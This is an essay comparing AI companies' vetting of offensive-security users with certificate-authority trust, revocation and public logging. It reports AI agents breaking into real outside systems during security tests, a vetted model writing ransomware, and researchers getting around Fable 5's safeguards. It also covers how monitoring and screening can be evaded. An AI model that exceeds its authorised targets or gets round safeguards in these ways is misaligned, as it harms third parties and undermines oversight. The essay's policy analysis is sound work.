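Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires more than a code-signing CA usually does, at least from firms that want to do offensive work. The requirements in Anthropic's current guide fall under three headings.

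| Kind of fact | Examples of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A passport or other government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie; an organisation's legal name, address and registration number | What the person or firm wants the model for |
| Competence | Certifications such as OSCP, a penetration-testing qualification; credit for a catalogued vulnerability; conference talks; a redacted test report | Whether she will use her skill only where the owner has agreed |
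| Control | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test; company-managed devices, frequent replacement of access keys and background checks on staff | Whether the confirmation will be true of the next target |

Not every applicant needs everything in the table. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check itself, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

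Identity evidence has some bearing on intent because an applicant who has shown her passport may hesitate to commit a crime through the same account. But she has reason to hesitate only if she thinks somebody could trace the crime to her, and the Fox Tempest case suggests that serious criminals will use another person's passport.

Competence is even less reassuring. Penetration testers and attackers need the same skills, so a gatekeeper that selects for skill will select the more dangerous of its hostile applicants. Credit for finding a vulnerability is the most useful evidence here, since it usually means that the applicant once reported a flaw she could have sold. An attacker could still report one minor flaw to gain admission and keep the serious ones to herself.

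Part of the control heading could work much like domain validation. If a tester says she has permission to attack a company's website, an AI company could give her a token and ask her to have the owner post it there. The result would be a yes or no from the system under test. For in-house and government teams, Anthropic instead takes the applicant's word. A token would have stopped the tester in the earlier example from passing off the haulage company as a client. It would not help with researchers who study malware or look for flaws in a common software library, because they have no single owner to ask.

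Anthropic doesn't rely on documents alone. In October it listed reasons it might refuse an organisation access, including that the organisation's main business fell outside defence, or that somebody might divert the capability to other uses. These are predictions, and two careful reviewers could disagree about them, just as Comodo's employee and managers did. The current guide omits the list and concentrates on what applicants should submit.

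In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes applying to the earlier, single-level program in April after a filter blocked a question about a programming tool. Approval came within a few days, with a warning that writing ransomware would remain off limits, but the model then wrote ransomware. Anthropic has since replaced that process, so the episode is weak evidence of how strict the present one is.

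Helton's comparison with banking holds up better. Banks must identify their customers, learn what each customer's normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. The program has versions of all three. But a bank can notice when a florist starts receiving large transfers from abroad, because that is unusual for a florist. Attacks are harder to flag as suspicious when they come from a penetration tester, whose normal work consists of them.

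### Why the request doesn't settle it

If documents can't reveal a user's intent, a gatekeeper can sometimes find it in what the user asks the model to do. Anthropic's ban on stated malicious intent will catch people who are careless or very honest about their plans, but anyone else can leave the plan out of their requests.

A user pastes in the code of a login page and asks for a way to get around it. She may have written the page, or the company that runs it may have hired her to test it. Or she may have lost her job there last week and want to break in. The model could require a letter of permission, but someone willing to break into a company would probably be willing to forge one.

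A longer record of a user's requests helps somewhat. If a user asks about one retailer's systems for a month and then about a bank's, the AI company may have reason to ask why. But consultants change clients often, and many can't tell an AI company who their clients are. The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI do is quite useful for narrowing down the suspicious cases, but someone must then find out facts that aren't in the transcript.

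### What stricter screening costs

Any gatekeeper that has to predict behaviour will make two kinds of mistakes, admitting hostile applicants and rejecting honest ones, and the two trade off against each other. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 50 are hostile and 9,950 are honest, and the gatekeeper can choose between two levels of strictness.

| Screening | Hostile applicants refused | Honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Defenders turned away |
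|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 5 | About 498 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 0.5 on average | 1,990 |

Moderate screening looks like a good tradeoff. It keeps out 45 attackers, though it also refuses about 11 defenders for each one because honest applicants are so much more common.

Moving from moderate to strict screening keeps out another 4.5 attackers and turns away almost 1,500 more defenders, or about 330 for each attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what one attacker could do with the model and how much the defenders lose. If the attacker could shut down a hospital network, turning away 330 defenders may be justified. If the attacker could do nearly as well with a freely available model, it probably isn't. One of the refused defenders might also have found the flaw in the hospital's software before the attacker did.

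The table's figures are for one application per person. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to honest people who sent the wrong document. But a hostile applicant may return under a different identity, as the malware authors did. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 41% chance of getting in, and moderate screening would admit about 20 of the 50 attackers instead of five. The true figure would be lower because attempts are not fully independent. For example, a reviewer may recognise a forged document the second time. But if an admitted attacker resells access, as Fox Tempest did with signatures, more people get access than were admitted.

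Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published error rates that could replace these invented ones, and both would struggle to measure them. A refused applicant rarely proves afterwards that she was honest, and an admitted attacker has good reason to stay hidden. Domain validation is easier. When CAs started fetching the token from several places, they made impersonation harder without having to turn away more legitimate domain owners.

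### The case of TrustCor

Defenders of the precedent can reply that root programs judge character too. TrustCor is good evidence for this, since browser makers removed it without proof that it had issued a bad certificate.

The case began publicly on 8 November 2022, when Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, posted *concerns about Trustcor* (Reardon, 2022) on Mozilla's discussion forum. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been investigating spyware in Android apps made by a Panamanian company, Measurement Systems. TrustCor and Measurement Systems had registered in Panama a month apart, with the same corporate officers. TrustCor's encrypted email product, MsgSafe, appeared to send messages to TrustCor's server in a form that the server could read. Serge Egelman, another researcher, added that a test version of the MsgSafe app contained the same spyware. Reardon said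 more than once that he had no evidence of TrustCor misusing its power as a CA.

Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied within hours. She gave TrustCor two weeks to explain its ownership and how the spyware had got into its app. She also set out Mozilla's possible responses, from restoring full trust if TrustCor cleared itself to quickly removing it if evidence of misused certificates turned up. A TrustCor executive answered the same day. She said the company had abandoned the app years earlier, and suggested that outsiders had set up companies with similar names. Her answers did not satisfy Mozilla, which stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates from the end of November. Google followed in December, and its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2023) gave "loss of confidence" in TrustCor as the reason.

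Mozilla's judgement of TrustCor was certainly about character, so the objection is partly right. Root programs do more than run automated checks. But Mozilla had company filings, domain registrations and an app's code, so it didn't have to guess what TrustCor would do next. Other people could examine this evidence, and TrustCor could contest it in front of them. Mozilla then asked whether a company with that record should hold so much power.

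An AI company can do something similar with a large security firm that has years of published work and many former clients. It can do much less with a freelancer who registered last month, especially since it aims to answer many applicants within two days. Public evidence can also be missed. Browsers trusted TrustCor while much of the evidence against it was in registers and app archives, and the researchers who assembled that evidence had started out looking for something else.

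### When the agent leaves the job

The danger discussed so far comes from users with bad intentions, but an AI agent can also take steps that nobody asked for, as several did during 2026. A CA can reasonably stop worrying once the right person holds a website's private key, because the key doesn't sign anything on its own.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had meant the models to attack only simulated targets. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

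AI developers are about as well vetted as users can be, yet their models still attacked strangers' systems during testing. The same could happen to a penetration tester with a valid contract, a clean record and every certificate on Anthropic's list. If her agent moves from the retailer's network into the haulage company's, her good intentions won't protect the haulage company. They may also delay discovery of the intrusion, because she has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

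One of Anthropic's requirements does address this. Firms with Red Team or Specialized Access must have outbound network controls, which limit what their computers can connect to. If a firm allows connections only to the systems named in its contract, the controls should block an agent that strays, whatever its user intended. An outsider could test the controls by trying to connect through them, much as a CA fetches a token. For now, Anthropic asks the firm to attest that the controls are in place.

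## What revocation stops and what it cannot

The certificate precedent's second premise is that a gatekeeper can withdraw trust it has given. This matters because even careful checks will sometimes admit the wrong applicant. A browser maker can stop up-to-date copies of its browser from accepting a CA's signatures. An AI company can close a defender's account, but she may already have working exploits saved on her laptop.

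### How a browser finds out that a certificate is bad

Suppose a thief copies the private key from a bank's server. The bank notices and gets a new certificate with a new key, but the old certificate is still properly signed and in date, so the thief can keep using it to impersonate the bank. The bank therefore asks its CA to revoke the old certificate. In serious cases, industry rules give the CA 24 hours to do this. The revocation then has to reach every customer's browser, and for most of the web's history it often didn't.

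The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. Each CA publishes signed lists of the serial numbers it has revoked, and a browser can check any certificate against them. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB. The lists keep changing, and no browser downloads them all every day.

Browsers tried asking about one certificate at a time instead. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser contacts the CA while the page is loading, and the CA sends back a signed answer that stays valid for a few days. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by an engineer who worked on Chrome, explains why this protected almost nobody. When no answer comes, a browser can either block the page (hard-fail) or load it anyway (soft-fail). Browsers chose to soft-fail because hotel wifi often blocks outside connections until the guest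 has logged in, and because hard-failing would let an attacker take down a large number of websites by knocking out one CA's server.

But the thief can use the bank's stolen key only if he can intercept a customer's traffic, perhaps by running a fake wifi hotspot in a café. From there he can also block her browser's revocation check with the CA, a kind of check that ImperialViolet (2012) compared to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". When her browser gets no reply, it loads his page.

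The checks also slowed pages down and revealed to the CA which sites each person was visiting. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

Browser makers now send revocation data to browsers in advance. Google compiles a short list of important revocations and delivers it to Chrome with other updates. Firefox gets a compressed list of every revoked certificate that appears in the public logs. Mozilla says the list refreshes every 12 hours and takes about 300 kB of downloads a day. By its count, Chrome's list was twice that size and held only about 35,000 of some four million revocations. Mozilla includes them all because CAs give no reason for roughly half, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. A thief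 in a café gains nothing by blocking a single revocation check, because the browser already has the data. He would have to block his victim's updates for a long time.

The other remedy is to make certificates expire sooner, since a browser can check a date without contacting anyone. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls this check "incredibly reliable", whereas revocation needs several parties to act and some of them don't. Apple proposed the ballot, and it passed with no votes against. The old maximum lifetime was 398 days. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it fell to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* recommends going down to six days.

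Hardman points out that short lifetimes leave a gap, because renewing a certificate doesn't prove that the owner changed the key. If the bank hasn't noticed the theft and renews with the same key, the thief can use the new certificate too.

### Why browser makers give notice

Revocation applies to individual certificates. When a root program loses confidence in a whole CA, it can distrust the CA immediately or from a set date. Setting a date protects websites that chose the CA in good faith.

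In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, an established CA. Certificates issued by the cut-off date, later moved to 11 November, would keep working until they expired. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and did not allege a break-in. Hardman notes that Entrust had hundreds of thousands of active certificates. If Chrome had rejected them all overnight, people trying to reach a hospital or a tax office would have seen a full-page warning. Instead, sites had more than four months to choose another CA, and longer if their existing certificates lasted past the deadline.

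Google treated Symantec's certificates similarly, but in more stages, after finding that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, in spring 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the most at risk. Chrome 70 rejected the rest, as gHacks' *Google* reported. Site owners could get replacements from any other CA that Chrome trusted.

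In both cases, people kept relying on a CA after Google had publicly lost faith in it. That is acceptable when the problem is sloppiness, but if an intruder has the CA's signing key, a longer notice period gives him more time to forge certificates.

An AI company could copy some of this. If a security firm's only fault was careless paperwork, the company could bar it from using the model on new projects but let it finish current ones. Cutting off access overnight would hurt the firm's clients, such as a hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack.

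Giving a firm notice before revoking its access is much riskier if the AI company suspects misuse, because the firm could spend the time stockpiling exploits. Websites can stockpile too, and Google acknowledged in its announcement that a site could put off the problem by collecting a fresh Entrust certificate just before the deadline. But that certificate would eventually expire, while an exploit saved on the last day of a notice period keeps working until somebody fixes the flaw.

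### What a defender keeps after losing access

Suppose Anthropic finds out that the testing firm's employee pointed Claude at a haulage company that had never hired her, and withdraws the firm's grant. By then, the grant has given her an account, findings and skill, and has allowed her to do harm.

Closing the account is the easy part of revocation because the model runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The account holder's next request fails, and no victim has to install anything. In this respect an AI company is better placed than a root program, whose decision takes effect only as browsers receive it.

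The findings are files on her computer. She may have an exploit from the retailer's job, and perhaps details of a few flaws in software that thousands of other companies also run. Anthropic could require former users to delete such material, and an honest firm would probably comply. But she could have copied the files to a memory stick, and nobody could show that she hadn't.

When an AI company revokes a tester's access to its model, it can't take back what she has learned. If she has watched a strong model attack a login system, she knows what to try next time. It is hard to say how much this matters. A good tester may learn a method that she can use for years, while a beginner who copied the model's output may be unable to repeat any of it without the model.

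Revocation also cannot undo the harm. If she sold copies of the haulage company's customer records, the buyers still have them. The company can sue her and the police can arrest her, but both remedies existed before vetting programs did.

Withdrawal therefore works on only one of the four parts, the account. It is still worth having, because new findings come from the account, and a user with bad intentions might have made hundreds more. An access grant that expires on a fixed date has the same limit, since its expiry also ends only the account.

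### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly access to a model can end. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived.

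The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned clients to look for internal tools and automated agents that called the two models, which could also stop working.

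Websites with Entrust certificates had months to prepare, but Anthropic's customers had no time. An American security team that was repairing its own software lost access to the model along with everyone else, although the team had broken no rule and wasn't the target of the order.

The episode is good evidence that access can be withdrawn quickly. It is weaker evidence that withdrawal has to affect everyone, because Anthropic can end one firm's access without ending the others'. The order was hard to apply selectively because it depended on citizenship, which Anthropic couldn't look up for individual users. A gatekeeper that might have to cut off only some of its users needs to know in advance who they are.

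The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the case was minor, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Whoever was right about the danger, switching off the model did not fix the flaws Amazon had reported, and the researchers still had their results. Anthropic said the flaws were already known, so this mattered little in this case.

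Access came back in steps. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Glasswing partners outside the first approved group had to wait while Anthropic negotiated their access to Mythos 5 with the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the terms. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It admitted that the classifier would also block harmless coding work more often. It promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell the government about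 serious ways around its safeguards and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that the model had become more restrictive.

### Patching is the nearest thing to revocation

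An exploit stops working on a machine when the machine's owner installs a fix for the flaw, so an installed patch is the counterpart of revocation for a finding. Someone has to report the flaw to the software's maintainers, who must write and release a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. An AI company can help with the report and perhaps suggest a fix, but it has no control over whether users install it.

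A company that revokes a user's access could search the sessions it still holds and report the flaws the user found to the maintainers. They could then start repairing flaws the user had kept to herself. The search would miss anything older than the retained data. Anthropic, for example, required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days.

A patch can also show attackers the vulnerability it fixes, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software. People who install the patch become safer, but those who don't may face more attackers than before. Revocation lacks this side effect because revoking a stolen certificate doesn't show anyone how to forge another.

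Suppose a defender loses her access grant while holding 12 findings that nobody has fixed. Owners patch eight of them after 30 days and the other four after 120 days. If a flaw-day is one day on which one finding still works, her findings add up to 8 × 30 + 4 × 120 = 720 flaw-days. Now suppose a CA has issued 12 bad certificates and browsers block them all within two days. That is plausible for Firefox, since the CA has 24 hours to revoke in serious cases and the browser's list refreshes every 12 hours. The exposure is at most 24 certificate-days, a thirtieth as much.

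Revocation keeps exposure short only if browsers block the bad certificates. If browsers never learn that a certificate was revoked, exposure lasts until the certificate expires, which can take much longer than the patches did.

| What remains usable after the decision | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 findings, patched after 30 or 120 days | 8 × 30 + 4 × 120 | 720 flaw-days |
| 12 certificates, blocked within two days | 12 × 2 | 24 certificate-days |
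| 12 new certificates, never blocked, current 200-day limit | 12 × 200 | 2,400 certificate-days |
| 12 new certificates, never blocked, 47-day limit from 2029 | 12 × 47 | 564 certificate-days |

With today's lifetimes, certificates that the blocklists miss could stay usable for longer than the findings, which is a good argument for the 47-day limit. But even the longest-lasting certificates in the table expire at a known time, while the findings have an end date only because the example assumes one. If a tenth of owners never install the patch, the exploit keeps working on their machines indefinitely.

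The four slow flaws account for two-thirds of the 720 flaw-days. Fixing them in 60 days instead of 120 would save 240 flaw-days, twice as much as halving the time for the eight quick ones. How long a flaw takes to fix depends largely on who has to install the fix. A bank can fix a flaw in its own website in an afternoon because it runs the only copy. A flaw in a widely used library may be in hundreds of products, and each manufacturer has to update its product before its customers can install the fix.

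Flaw-days and certificate-days aren't equally dangerous, either. A thief with a bad certificate still has to intercept somebody's traffic. An exploit for a common operating system may work from anywhere, or it may need conditions that rarely occur.

### How many findings have been fixed

The best public figures come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. The counts on its dashboard, updated on 2 November, shrink quickly from one stage to the next (Anthropic, 2026).

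| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

About one reported flaw in eight has been "patched upstream", meaning that the maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic warns that a release doesn't guarantee that the fix is widely installed, so the share of flaws that can no longer be exploited anywhere must be lower.

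Some of the gap may be findings that need no fix. Of the reported findings, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and Anthropic says these may include false positives. But Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they have not yet had the capacity to report, so maintainers can't start fixing them.

On 22 May the same dashboard showed patches for 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%. That share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The models are finding flaws faster than volunteers and small teams can deal with them.

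VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher count. It found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in early September, while the total had grown by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The larger figure includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. It is the better guide to how many flaws have a patch. VulnCheck's comparison of fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, since maintainers haven't heard about most of them. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its post ends with an advertisement.)

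VulnCheck is more convincing about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic now sends some projects, at their request, findings that no human has checked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. Each rejected report took time that could have gone into a patch. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because so many were arriving. Attackers can therefore read about flaws that the reporter considers less serious before a fix exists.

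These figures exclude the far larger number of flaws that Glasswing partners have found themselves, and outsiders can't see how many the partners have fixed. A company such as Microsoft can patch its own code without asking a volunteer, so it may fix a much larger share of its flaws. But some of its customers may put off updates for years.

An unpatched flaw doesn't always lead to an attack. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Most of the exposure in the invented example might likewise pass without incident. But that count covers only public flaws and attacks that somebody noticed, and a former user with a private exploit would try to keep both the flaw and any attack hidden.

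### The mail that DigiNotar's intruders had already read

Someone defending the precedent could reply that forged certificates can do permanent harm too. After the 2011 DigiNotar break-in, revoking the forged certificates didn't erase what the intruders had learned from reading dissidents' mail. If a message named other members of a group, those people were still in danger after browsers had blocked every forged certificate.

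This is true, so neither kind of gatekeeper can undo harm. Revocation can't make the dissident's mail private again or recover the haulage company's records once they have been sold. If permanent harm alone ruled out private gatekeeping, it would rule out the certificate system as well as vetting by AI companies.

After browser makers blocked DigiNotar's certificates, an intruder who had kept copies could no longer use them against anyone with an updated browser. But revoking a defender's access doesn't disable the exploits she has already saved. She can still use one she saved in March to attack a hospital in June, even if she had never thought of attacking it before.

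Revoking a certificate doesn't stop all the harm. People who don't update their browsers may still accept it, and a password found in intercepted mail opens the account until its owner changes it. Google could at least tell its users to change their passwords. To give a similar warning about a saved exploit, an AI company would have to know that the exploit exists and who runs the software it attacks.

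## Public certificate logs and private access records

A Gmail user in Iran helped expose the DigiNotar break-in. In August 2011, his copy of Chrome showed a warning when he tried to reach his mail, and he asked about it on a Google help forum. Chrome detected the forged certificate because Google had built a list of its own sites' proper keys into the browser. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate. By then it was about seven weeks old. If the intruders had forged certificates only for sites whose keys weren't built into Chrome, they might have gone undetected for much longer.

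The precedent's third premise is that people discover abuse soon enough to limit the damage, and with enough evidence to trace it. Detection and tracing were poor for certificates in 2011. They are much better now because of Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs that Google engineers designed after the break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep detailed records, but hardly anyone outside the companies can read them.

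### How a certificate gets into a public log

Suppose the baker wants a certificate for her shop's website, and the CA has already checked that she controls the domain.

1. The CA prepares a draft with the same name, key and dates as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. It sends the draft to several logs, which Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and a few other organisations run.
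2. Each log sends back a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate to its public record within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the baker.
4. When a customer visits the shop's website, her browser checks the promises. Chrome and Safari want two or three of them, depending on how long the certificate lasts, and at least two different operators must have signed them.

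Outsiders also need to be able to check, without downloading the whole log, that its operator kept its promise. The operator makes this possible with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, usually 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same number.

If a log holds eight certificates, for example, its software hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing to get two hashes, then a single hash called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

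If the baker's certificate is number 3, the log's operator can prove that it is in the log by giving her only three hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the hash covering certificates 1 and 2, and the hash covering certificates 5 to 8. She hashes her own certificate, then combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final hash matches the signed root, her certificate is in the log, because the operator could not have invented hashes that produce that root.

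Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of certificates it can hold, so a proof from a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes.

| Certificates in the log | Hashes in a proof | Size at 32 bytes per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, so an operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator could still show different trees to different people, but anyone who compared the signed roots would find out and have the operator's signatures as evidence.

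Browsers normally accept a promise that a certificate will be logged, without proof that it has been. Hurst, writing on Unmitigated Risk, describes a redesign called Merkle Tree Certificates that would close this gap. Signatures that can resist quantum computers are too large for today's system, so a CA would add certificates to its own tree and sign the root once for a whole batch. Each certificate would carry a short proof that it is in the tree, so a CA could no longer issue a certificate before logging it.

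### Why certificate logs catch mistakes

Chrome began rejecting new certificates in 2018 unless they came with a public log's signed promise to list them. Safari followed later that year, and Firefox on desktop in 2025. An attacker who persuades a CA to issue him a certificate therefore has to let the CA publish it, or most browsers will refuse it.

Once a wrongly issued certificate is public, the owner of the domain can recognise it. The baker knows she ordered one certificate from Let's Encrypt. If another appears for her domain from a CA she has never heard of, she knows something is wrong, even without any expertise in how CAs work. She doesn't have to search the logs herself, because several services will email her when a new certificate appears.

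Audits provide a much weaker check than CT, which lets site owners inspect every logged certificate in their own name. Hurst points out that accountants, not security specialists, usually carry out the audits. They look at a small sample of transactions from evidence supplied by the organisation they audit, which also pays them.

### Eighteen months of certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log helps only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, the small Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned about them only in early September 2025, after outsiders noticed them. By then, the oldest had been in the logs for about 18 months.

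Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice, because it runs CT logs and offers customers a service that warns them about new certificates for their domains. It admitted that its alerts had missed certificates for IP addresses. It also had too many names and new certificates for its staff to review them all by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and had kept control of the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

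The logs still let investigators quickly establish how many certificates Fina had issued and when. Without them, investigators would have had to rely on Fina's word. But 1.1.1.1 is one of the best-known addresses on the internet, and it belongs to a security company. A small haulage firm is unlikely to watch a log more carefully than Cloudflare did, even if the log contains something the firm could recognise.

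### An exploit works whether or not anyone logged it

If Anthropic published a log of every exploit its models wrote, the log would do little to hinder the penetration tester who attacked the haulage company. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but the company's server would run her code whether or not it came with proof of logging.

Anthropic could make logging a condition of using its model and so get a nearly complete record of what the model produced. The record would miss an exploit that the tester finished by hand from a hint, or one produced with another company's model. Anthropic would also be enforcing the rule on itself. A browser maker checks that a CA has used the logs, but no outsider could refuse a session that Anthropic had left out of its records.

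The haulage company would also struggle to recognise itself in the log. A typical session might contain some code from a login page, the version number of a common library and a request for a working exploit. If the tester was working on a copy of the software on her own laptop, the victim's name need not appear. If it did, everyone except the haulage company would take the entry for an ordinary test of a client's systems.

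### Who can read the records that exist

Defenders in these programs accept more monitoring than ordinary customers do. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's October expansion accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each version might look harmless on its own. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had an agreement that Anthropic would keep nothing. It can keep flagged conversations longer.

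By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it. Each time they do, the system records it in a tamper-proof log. Some customers can also get audit logs of access to their data. This logging is probably the closest thing Anthropic has to CT, but it exists to protect customers from Anthropic's staff, and the haulage company needs protection from one of those customers.

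According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some organisations can get a temporary exemption from the retention rule for the Fable models, for instance because of their privacy obligations. Anthropic says organisations exempt for Fable or Mythos can also use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review of flagged sessions, which the program normally requires, so Anthropic currently admits only Bedrock customers who have the exemption.

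Customers have also objected to Anthropic's data retention policy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can monitor sessions automatically without human review at Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys.

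OpenAI is moving the same way. When businesses connect their software to its models through its API, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their prompts and answers left out of these logs, but OpenAI doesn't give vetted defenders this option automatically. In August the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's sessions without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that staff see only an alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more.

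This is a reasonable way to treat an honest bank, and it may also work when one employee of an honest firm misbehaves, because her managers can read the full alert. It works much less well if the firm itself is dishonest. OpenAI might close the account based on the category and severity, but it wouldn't know from them whom to warn. The firm would have the details and good reason to withhold them. OpenAI reserves the right to keep and read flagged content from specific customers when it is investigating severe risks, though it has to notify them in writing first.

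Even the ordinary 30-day retention period may be too short. Suppose the tester attacks the haulage company on 1 March and the ransom demand arrives on 20 April. If no automated system flagged the session, Anthropic will have deleted the record of it by then.

### The dispute over Daybreak sessions

The records are sensitive enough that OpenAI's vetted users objected to how it planned to use them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI emailed members of Daybreak Blue that from 29 November it could use their sessions on personal accounts to train its models.

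Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that Daybreak members must turn on extra account security, which automatically switches off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations. OpenAI had not previously trained on Daybreak Blue sessions, but members received an email saying that it would now do so even with that setting off. The stated purpose was to improve safeguards against cyber misuse. Business and enterprise accounts were exempt.

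Security researchers complained publicly because their sessions can contain unpublished, unpatched flaws, often from work for clients. A researcher who has promised secrecy can't put such material into a training set she doesn't control. Within hours OpenAI promised a separate opt-out. AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026) noted on 4 November that the option had not yet appeared in the product. OpenAI also kept the right to use flagged sessions for safety work even if the user had opted out.

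OpenAI's purpose was defensible, since a filter has to learn to tell legitimate attack work from crime, and real sessions from vetted defenders are probably the best available examples of legitimate work. But these researchers objected when OpenAI wanted to reuse the data internally, even though they had already agreed to identity checks and monitoring. They would be very unlikely to accept a public log of it.

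### What the companies publish about grants

The need to keep session records private doesn't explain why the full list of access grants is private too. Anyone can download Mozilla's list of trusted CAs and read the public discussion of why Mozilla removed a particular CA. For AI access grants, the public gets only partial lists and round numbers.

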